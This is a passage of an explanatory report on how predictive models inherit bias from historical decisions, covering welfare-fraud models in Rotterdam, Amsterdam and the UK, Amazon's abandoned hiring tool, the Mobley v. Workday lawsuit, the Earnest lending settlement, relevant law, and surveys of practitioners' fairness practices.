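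These tests do not explain why the model learned to score such groups higher. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cause was how the city chose its earlier cases. Some came from anonymous tips, and others from "theme investigations" of whole categories of people, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. But investigating a group too often does not necessarily raise its score. Rotterdam's model learned only from people who had been investigated, so bias reversal could even have lowered it. Investigators may instead have been quicker to find fault with some groups, or tips about some groups may have been more often correct. People who read Dutch poorly may also have made more mistakes on their forms, which the label did not distinguish from fraud. To choose between these explanations, an auditor would need the outcomes of investigations, preferably those of people the city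 had selected at random.

In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at its performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

Rotterdam accepted the findings. It said that its own tests had found similar bias, which remained after it had changed the features four times, and that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. It also said that the model was one of three ways of choosing people for an interview, along with random samples and theme investigations. The city suspended the model in 2021. By then, according to an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, external auditors had criticised the model, partly because residents could not find out whether it had flagged them.

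### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias in advance

Amsterdam spent years trying to build Smart Check, a welfare model that would be fair from the start. The city wanted it to reduce the number of applicants investigated, identify more applications that should be rejected, and outperform caseworkers without disadvantaging vulnerable groups. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city complied immediately. It later supplied results for each group, but not individual records.

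Smart Check predicted whether a welfare application was "investigation-worthy", a judgement that staff had previously made. It used 15 features, none of which was sex or ethnicity, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations and admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Over half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although staff had normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

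The city had to choose a fairness criterion, and the choice affected which group seemed disadvantaged. These figures are for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
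| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second measure, because flags against them were more likely to be wrong, and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose the third measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across the groups.

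This criterion has a drawback when base rates differ. If p is the share of a group that is investigation-worthy, then

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

The table implies a base rate p of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city equalised the false positive shares at these base rates, then among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch ones would still be about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch ones. If staff had been too ready to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the true base rates would be closer together.

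Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The staff's own decisions were also biased, but against women, whom they were more likely to investigate wrongly than men. If anything, staff were less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

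The city then reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the training data. The false positive shares for the two groups became almost equal, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as expected from the conflict between fairness criteria. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also widened. The city did not try to correct for sex.

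From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application in a pilot. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the bias the city had set out to fix. The model also led to more investigations but was not much better than staff at finding applications that needed investigating. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the project.

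Lighthouse Reports attributes part of the failure to the cut-off for flagging people. Cases worth investigating were heavily overrepresented in the training data, so the model flagged too many people, and a higher cut-off would have helped. The cut-off doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting was designed around past cases, and applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from them, but the published results can't show whether this caused the change. They also can't show whether staff would have been fairer in those months, because the model had completely replaced their screening.

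The City of Amsterdam stated in its public register of algorithms that an employee checked what the model flagged. Such a check can prevent a wrongful rejection, but it doesn't spare an innocent applicant the investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

### The UK welfare department's analysis of its own model

In the UK, new claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to predict which requests are fraudulent. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the DWP trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. The model scored about a million people in one year, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms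 Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

The department's first analysis of the model's fairness became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, requested it under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised to publish such analyses after a parliamentary committee criticised its understanding of machine learning.

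*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which the UK Department for Work and Pensions published in July 2025, covers the year to March 2025. The department tested demographic parity by comparing how often the model referred each group's requests to an employee as high-risk. It tested predictive parity by comparing how often the employee then refused the advance, which it counts as a correct referral. Following the four-fifths rule, it treats ratios outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable.

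| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of correct-referral rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The ratio of referral rates for claimants aged 66 and over was 49, but they made only 0.1% of the requests. They are also an unusual group, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit.

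DWP is satisfied if both ratios for a group are above 1 or both are below it, because it reasons that a group with more fraud should have more referrals. It therefore saw a problem for non-UK nationals and for claimants aged 45 and over, and decided to retrain the model. It kept using the model in the meantime, concluding that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination".

The department's test is easy to pass. It rated the result for couples as good because both ratios were below 1. But the model referred couples 83% as often as single claimants, even though a referral was only a quarter as likely to be correct for a couple. This suggests that the model referred couples on weaker evidence.

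Amsterdam's criterion gives another view of the same figures. Let r be a group's ratio of referral rates, c its ratio of correct-referral rates, and h the share of referrals in the comparison group that are correct. Relative to the comparison group, the share of all the group's requests that the model wrongly refers is

r × (1 − ch) / (1 − h)

Whenever c is below 1, this is larger than r. Non-UK nationals were therefore wrongly referred at least 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and claimants aged 55 to 65 at least 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. The department's tables give only ratios, so h is unknown, but if half of the referrals in the younger group were correct, the older group would have been wrongly referred about four times as often.

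DWP replies that its employees make every decision. They see no risk score and are not told that a referral came from the model, and the department mixes in some requests that the model rated as low-risk. These precautions should reduce automation bias. A claimant whose request is referred and then approved waits a median of one extra day, so a wrong referral does much less harm than in Rotterdam. The department also argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so the group recorded on a fraudulent request may not be the claimant's real one.

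But the employees' decisions also determine which referrals count as correct. If employees were too ready to refuse non-UK nationals, the ratio of 0.97 would not show it. Past decisions are also the model's training labels. Age is the only characteristic protected by British equality law that the analysis covers. Too few claimants whom the model rated as high-risk had answered the optional questions about the other characteristics, so the department did not test for disparities by race or sex.

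In a letter to MPs, DWP said the model had directly saved under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that employees refused. It paid out £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. DWP argues that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random sampling, and that its controls as a whole have prevented much larger losses. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is also testing a model to choose which existing claims to review, and has again said that staff will make all decisions.

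### What code and training data add to outcome figures

Agencies rarely release their models, so most audits have relied on the models' outputs, as ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS did. Reporters who worked on the Rotterdam investigation make this point in an article for the Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder.

Outcome figures can show that a group fares worse, but not which part of the model is responsible. The high referral rate for non-UK nationals in Britain could come from an input that records nationality, from a proxy feature, or from fraudulent claims that happen to resemble theirs. An outsider with access to the model could change one entry at a time, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. But the department has withheld the model's architecture and a description of its training data, according to its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The Independent Monitoring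 Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the case in August 2026 without further action, according to *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

Rotterdam's code contained a script for checking whether the model selected too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it had never used the script.

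The training data for Rotterdam's model had another fault, which a table of results would not have revealed. Age was by far the most important feature in the model, and younger people got higher risk scores. Yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model's highest scores were therefore based on very few examples. About half of the people in the data had broken the rules, compared with 21% in the city's random sample, so the scores also overstated risk in general.

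Auditors need data on outcomes, as well as access to a model, to measure how often it is wrong. The Rotterdam journalists could explain how the model scored a person but not how often the scores were wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues could do both because they had medical records as well as the model's inputs and scores. Those records also let them train new models and measure the effect of using a different label.

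Privacy law often prevents an agency from handing over individual records. Amsterdam instead ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned only totals, for eight demographic groupings and for the model before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports thinks other agencies could copy this arrangement, but it requires journalists to trust the agency's figures. The city could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test sets, and some of its new figures differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but they could not check them against the individual records.

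## Company failures, lawsuits and settlements

News reports, court filings and settlements contain details that companies rarely publish, such as the words a model penalised or the inputs a lender used. They can't show how common discrimination is, because a case attracts attention only when someone suspects a problem. In many cases, the company also abandons its tool or settles before anyone tests the facts.

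### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Almost everything known about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five people familiar with the project. In 2014, an Amazon team began work on programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (Recruiter, 2018) reports that the team trained the programs on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. In 2015, Amazon realised that the programs were not treating men and women alike when rating candidates for software development and other technical jobs.

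Amazon's hiring programs marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges that the sources did not name. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to particular terms, but couldn't be sure they would not use other proxy features. The programs also produced almost random results. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* dates the project's end to early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

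Amazon never published the programs, the training data or any test results. It is also not publicly known what the programs were trained to predict, and without that, the usual explanation that most of the CVs came from men is incomplete. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and recruiters hire 10% of each. Nine in ten of the people hired are men, but a model that predicts hiring would have no basis for penalising the word "women's", because women were as likely to be hired as men. It would learn a penalty if recruiters had hired women less often than men with similar CVs. A program that scored CVs by their similarity to those Amazon usually received could penalise the word just because it was rare.

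Isley and colleagues suggested in 2026 that the programs may instead have used signs of sex as a substitute for relevant information missing from the CVs. For example, recruiters might hire half of the applicants who pass a coding test and nobody else. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women pass, recruiters hire 20% of the men and 10% of the women. A model given the CVs but not the test results will give women lower scores, including the women who passed.

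If this is what happened, Amazon could have improved the programs by adding the missing information, but if its recruiters had been prejudiced, it would have needed a different label. Either way, the tool would have marked down qualified women. Amazon has released nothing that lets an outsider tell which explanation is right, so the case is weaker evidence of prejudiced hiring records than its fame suggests.

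### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in a federal court in California. He said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that employers had rejected him every time. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His CV lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so a model could infer his race, sex and approximate age from that line.

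Workday argued that employment discrimination law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it. In July the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the main part of the revised case to proceed. Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, pointed out that the federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and that employers cannot escape liability by handing hiring to someone else. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed hiring to Workday. She rejected his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had intended to discriminate, which left the disparate-impact claims.

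When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case, quotes Lin's reasoning that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the alleged use of biased training data, made discrimination a plausible inference. Plausibility is a low standard, and a long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024: about 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had this chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If the chance were 2%, as it might be for sought-after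 jobs, about one in eight would.

### What the 2025 certification decided

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and Workday then passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

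One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match on a scale that includes "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Lin wrote that a person with a "low" score could belong to the group, but left the two sides to work out whether any score below "strong" would count. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications over the period and that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the group's size was no reason to withhold notice. She allowed older applicants to try to prove together that the software disadvantaged them, but did not decide whether it had.

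Mobley's allegation about training data is that a second tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, learns only from a company's existing employees and recommends members of a protected group less often if the employer disfavours them. If he is right, the tool is trained on past hiring decisions, the kind of label most likely to pass on bias. Workday told the court that the Connector only links employers to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this at the time. It also disputes the broader claim that it trains its AI on employers' workforces. Workday says Candidate Skills Match compares an application with a job posting. If so, past bias would have to enter in some other way, such as through how the software recognises skills.

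In July 2025 Lin extended the group to applicants scored, ranked or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. According to HR Dive, she later rejected an argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported in July 2026 that she had refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under that law.

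### California law and signs of disability

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on a later version of the complaint. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she let claims from these out-of-state applicants proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that a vendor is directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring, so the claim against Workday does not depend on proving that its customers are liable.

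One plaintiff alleges discrimination based on physical disabilities, including asthma and a history of cancer. She says that hiring software can infer illness from employment gaps, medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. If so, an employment gap would be a proxy for disability. Lin allowed the claim to continue without deciding whether screening people by employment gaps is unlawful, or whether Workday's software does it. Lawyers at Duane Morris point out that Workday had challenged only whether the plaintiff had permission to add these allegations, not whether they were legally sufficient. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not sought permission to add it.

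### Where the case stands

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday says that the challenged features came from two different companies and used different training data, and that each customer chooses whether to enable and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

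Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so this similarity is weak evidence about the software's effect. A comparison could be strong evidence if it covered every applicant and showed whether older people did relatively worse where employers used the features.

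Workday calls the discrimination claims false and says that its recruiting tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (quoted in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The company told Fortune (2025) that it does not train the tools to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability. Even if that is true, it does not resolve a disparate-impact claim, because a tool can disadvantage a group without identifying its members. No court has found Workday's tools discriminatory.

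### Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. Her office alleged that the company's use of the cohort default rate in its model for refinancing loans penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. The cohort default rate is the share of a college's former students who default on federal student loans within a set period.

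The default rate describes an applicant's college, not the applicant. If two graduates have the same income, debts and payment history, but 15% of borrowers from the first graduate's college defaulted and only 3% from the second's, a model that uses the rate may offer the first graduate a worse loan. Students from families with little wealth have less to fall back on when they can't make a payment, and colleges that enrol many of them tend to have higher default rates. The records may therefore be accurate and still carry historical bias. Because some colleges enrol mostly Black students, the rate can also act as a proxy for race.

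The attorney general's office also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions and had not tested its models for disparate impact. The case is unusual because the complaint covered both a biased input and a doubtful label. The office further alleged that a human-written rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

Earnest agreed to pay, adopt written policies governing its models, test the models for unfair results and report to the attorney general. The case ended without a trial, so no court examined the size of the disparity or decided whether the default rate predicted repayment well enough to justify its use, which would probably have been Earnest's main defence.

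### How the law stands

The settlement came as the US federal government was withdrawing from cases of this kind. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump directed agencies to "deprioritize" enforcement based on disparate impact, though Pinto Brown's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case* describes the order as directing them to cease it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit, and in December the Department of Justice repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

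Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley has done. But they must gather evidence and pay for their cases without much help from federal agencies.

States can also enforce their own laws. California's law covers vendors as well as employers, and Massachusetts used its consumer-protection and lending laws against Earnest. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not detect the age discrimination that Mobley alleges. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation.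 State auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law on high-risk AI systems. As enacted, it required developers and the organisations that use such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and other important services. The organisations using the systems also had to assess their likely effects. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, singling out Colorado's.

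The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems as high-risk if organisations use them to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who is eligible for public benefits. The main duties for these systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers in Colorado and the EU were reconsidering their rules on such systems in 2026, so an employer or lender would need to check the official texts for the current duties and dates.

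### Who can test for bias

Often no single company has all the scores, group memberships and outcomes that an auditor needs to test a hiring tool. Workday runs the software and stores the applications, but its contracts prohibit it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. Employers control that data and know whom they hired, but they don't have the model.

This division has already obstructed the Mobley case. The plaintiffs asked the court to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She found that the exception for court orders did not give Workday control of the data, because Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Meanwhile, the plaintiffs had demanded the data from other organisations,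 some of which told them to ask Workday.

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the data from those tests. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and the tests were meant to help them give legal advice. She also ruled that Workday had not given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a fact sheet. Workday can therefore tell the public that its tests confirm the tools do no harm, and outsiders can't check. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that privilege will cover it. Privilege may encourage companies to look for problems, because the results are less likely to be used against them, but it also keeps applicants from getting evidence they would need.

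Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The reports might show whether the company knew of a possible disparity. But they cover only one employer, and a workforce's make-up also depends on who applies and who stays.

An employer can test its own hiring results for bias, but it may have too few applicants to distinguish a real gap from chance. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of applicants under 40 and 35% of those over 40, which fails the four-fifths rule. If an employer has 40 applicants in each age group, the 15-point gap could easily arise by chance, since its standard error is about 11 points. If 100 similar employers combined their records, the standard error would fall to about 1 point and the gap would be unmistakable. Only the vendor, or someone else with access to many customers' data,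 can easily make that comparison.

A vendor's overall figures can show equal treatment on average and still hide bias at a particular firm, because employers configure the tools differently and advertise different jobs. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask vendors for documents showing how they test for bias, and to require promises of non-discrimination and transparency in their contracts. Such documents are useful, but they may describe other companies' applicants and settings.

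Responsibility also depends on who chose the criteria. In the 2025 order, Lin wrote that software that only applies an employer's own criteria is like a spreadsheet the employer uses to sort applicants by age. In that case Workday would not be liable as an agent, though the employer could be. A plaintiff therefore needs to know how the vendor built the tool and how it was configured, which applicants cannot see.

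As adopted, the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine the training data for bias before selling the system, and allows it to process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. The organisation using the system must assign trained people to oversee it, and must make sure that any input data the organisation controls are relevant. The provider of a hiring system would still need records from its customers to find out whether the people the system recommends go on to get the job.

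## What practitioners say they know and do: surveys and interviews

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed developers, data scientists and human resources staff to find out whether they know that historical data can be biased, know any fairness criteria, apply those criteria to their own models, and act on the results. These four things don't always go together. A lender's data scientist may know that earlier loan officers were prejudiced without knowing any fairness criterion. Someone who can define equalized odds may never have calculated it for their own model, and a team that calculates it and finds a gap may still release the model unchanged.

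The main studies cover fairness criteria, and how practitioners check for and correct bias, much better than they cover what practitioners know about past discrimination. None of them tests whether practitioners understand how a model picks up discrimination from earlier decisions. Researchers mostly ask about "fairness" or "bias" in general and rely on practitioners' own accounts. Only a few experiments have tested practitioners' ability.

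### Product teams at technology companies

In an early study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then ran an anonymous survey with 267 usable responses. The researchers defined practitioners as anyone on a team that used machine learning, from engineers to product managers. The interviewees worked mainly on products such as chatbots, image captioning, web search and tutoring software.

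To find interviewees, the researchers contacted teams whose products the press had criticised for unfairness, wrote to people they knew at other companies, and asked everyone to pass the invitation on. They distributed the survey in similar ways, and through social media and online forums.

Of the survey respondents who were asked, 49% said their team had found a possible fairness problem in its products, and 80% of the rest suspected problems they had missed. Few teams had a routine way of looking for such problems, and interviewees often learned of serious ones from customer complaints or the news. The survey skipped questions that did not seem to apply, so only about 69 people were asked about fairness metrics. About 16 of them said their team clearly had such metrics. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness high priority, while 36% said their team gave it no priority.

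Correction was less common than detection. About a fifth of respondents said their team had tried to fix a fairness problem, and 73% of those teams had collected more training data, which does not correct biased labels. Interviewees said they often couldn't tell what had caused a problem, and they worried that a fix would make the product worse in some other way. One team's image captioning program kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". A lender can't use a neutral answer like this because it must approve or refuse.

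### Developers with and without experience of fairness work

A later survey, *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues, 2023), gives a more favourable impression. The researchers recruited 117 people, mostly software engineers or data scientists, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept only those who said they had worked on machine learning projects in which fairness mattered, so the results can't show how common such work is.

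In this group, 86 people said they had used at least one of three kinds of fairness definition: statistical criteria such as demographic parity, criteria based on similarity between individuals, and causal criteria. At least 60% had some experience with each of five fairness toolkits, but this doesn't show that they checked every model. Respondents also rated fairness against six other qualities, including accuracy and security. They tended to rate fairness lower in most fields, including finance, but rated it above accuracy in law. Only 17 people rated the group of fields that includes finance and law.

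Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, took more care to avoid attracting people already interested in fairness. Their invitations, sent to personal contacts and posted on LinkedIn, asked for experience with AI projects and did not mention fairness. They interviewed 26 developers, researchers and managers whose projects covered 23 countries. Many participants worked on computer vision or telecommunications, and a few worked in banking or finance.

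These people knew much less about fairness criteria. Many at first confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model trained on a Covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, and another had never heard the term. A developer who equates accuracy with fairness would see nothing wrong with a model that accurately reproduces the decisions of prejudiced recruiters.

The interviews also covered how practitioners check for and correct bias. From the thirteenth interview onwards, nobody described a formal technique for making a model fairer, and some said they simply looked at the data. Recruitment probably explains much of the difference from Ferrara and colleagues' respondents, who had to report experience with fairness to take part, while the interviewees did not.

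### What Dutch public-health researchers reported

The most detailed recent figures come from public health. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 people at Dutch institutions between February and August 2025. They sent 105 personal invitations to researchers found through authorship records, professional networks and public listings. They also advertised the survey on social media and at academic events, and offered a prize draw for five €10 gift cards. More than half of the respondents were academics, and the rest were mainly public-health professionals, data scientists or engineers, and policymakers.

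Respondents rated how well their research group or organisation understood fairness, then answered questions about a project they had worked on. The table shows how many people chose each answer.

| What respondents rated | Not at all | Minimal | Moderate | Strong or full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far their group considered and understood fairness | 2 | 31 | 25 | 15 |
| How well the project defined fairness (72 answers) | 10 | 32 | 25 | 5 |
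| How thoroughly they evaluated and mitigated bias | 33 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Continued monitoring of fairness and training on bias | 41 | 18 | 6 | 8 |

About 20% of respondents said their group had strong or full understanding, though this is one member's opinion of colleagues rather than a test of knowledge. Few knew much about existing guidelines either. Altamirano and colleagues write that 73% knew of guidelines "but without concrete details", but in their tables only 40% gave that answer. Another 23% knew of guidelines in their field, and 10% had some in their own group or organisation.

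Most respondents said their group looked for bias in some way, but few said it measured bias formally. Two thirds said their group tested how sensitive its results were for underrepresented groups, and about half looked at the effect of demographic variables or discussed bias informally. Only 14% used fairness metrics or similar statistical methods, 11% used outside reviewers, and 12% had no measures in place.

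Correction was even less common. Forty-five per cent of respondents had done nothing to evaluate and mitigate bias in their project, and another 27% had done very little. The question combined evaluation with mitigation, so the answers don't distinguish teams that never checked for bias from teams that checked but changed nothing. For monitoring, 81% reported little or none. The tables show that the other 19% reported moderate or stronger monitoring. The text gives this figure as 11%, but that is the share who chose "strong" or "fully". Some projects may have had little to monitor because they never left the research stage.

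The size of the gap between awareness and action depends on the level at which they are compared. Forty respondents reported at least moderate understanding in their group, while 20 reported at least moderate mitigation and 14 at least moderate monitoring. But almost as many reported strong or full mitigation (14) as strong or full understanding (15). The published totals do not show whether these were the same people, but they suggest that part of the problem is a lack of knowledge, not only a failure to act on it.

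Respondents were much more willing to act in an imagined case. Altamirano and colleagues described a health app that gave people in poorer neighbourhoods fewer recommendations. Of the 72 who answered, 65 said they would accept some loss of accuracy to give everyone equal access, though 45 of them would accept only a small loss. Nobody said they would ignore the bias when writing a scientific paper about the app, but only eight said they would correct it immediately, and another 11 said they would suggest corrections. Because the app was hypothetical, these answers are weak evidence of what the same people would do under pressure from a hospital or a funder.

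### Whether practitioners know that records can carry discrimination

Altamirano and colleagues gave respondents a list of problems and let them tick those they had seen; 40% chose poor data quality and 29% chose underrepresentation. The survey did not ask about past discrimination in records, and the list had no entry for a label that undervalues one group, such as the use of health-care costs to measure patients' needs. The answers therefore can't show whether respondents understood that problem or had even heard of it.

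Some of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed clearly understood that models can reproduce bias in historical data. A technical director said that models assume the future will resemble the past, and asked whether it was a developer's place to choose a different future for society. On a team building software to mark essays, a designer explained that the training labels came from human markers, and the team suspected that irrelevant factors influenced the marks. An engineer on the team proposed rewriting essays in the style of another social group and checking whether the marks changed, which would be a correspondence experiment on the markers.

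The survey by Holstein and colleagues came closest to measuring concern about such labels. Of the respondents asked, 69% said that tools to reduce human bias in labelling or scoring would be very or extremely useful. Their answer implies some awareness of label bias, but it does not show that they would recognise the same problem in ten years of hiring decisions, which nobody made to serve as labels.

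In the survey by Ferrara and colleagues, one respondent wrote that an accurate lending model might rely on "historical data that reflects biased lending practices". Others recommended keeping sensitive attributes out of the training inputs, which leaves any proxy features in place. A well-written answer is weak evidence of knowledge, because people can get one from a chatbot. The researchers discarded ten submissions they suspected of containing chatbot answers.

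Boufaied and colleagues found that developers often thought about data, but mainly about whether it was balanced and complete. Twelve of the 26 participants defined fairness in terms of data quality and outcomes. The participant who had never heard of fairness eventually described it as a model's ability "to fairly learn from historical data". He also said that sensitive attributes should not influence decisions. His definition is reasonable if the records are sound, but it does not account for the possibility that the records are a source of unfairness.

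The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation based on interviews with nine practitioners who design, develop or govern AI systems. They attributed bias to historical inequities, to design assumptions that exclude some people, and to organisations that value speed over reflection. They also thought technical corrections alone would not make a system fair.

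This shows that some practitioners name history as a cause without being given a list of answers, but not how many would. A random sample of nine people would miss a view held by one practitioner in ten about 39% of the time. Malone-Gawu also combined the interviews with documents and published cases, and began from the position that AI systems reproduce existing inequities, which may have shaped the conversations. A practitioner can also know that history matters without knowing whether a particular model will repeat past prejudice or reverse it.

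### Missing data on race and other characteristics

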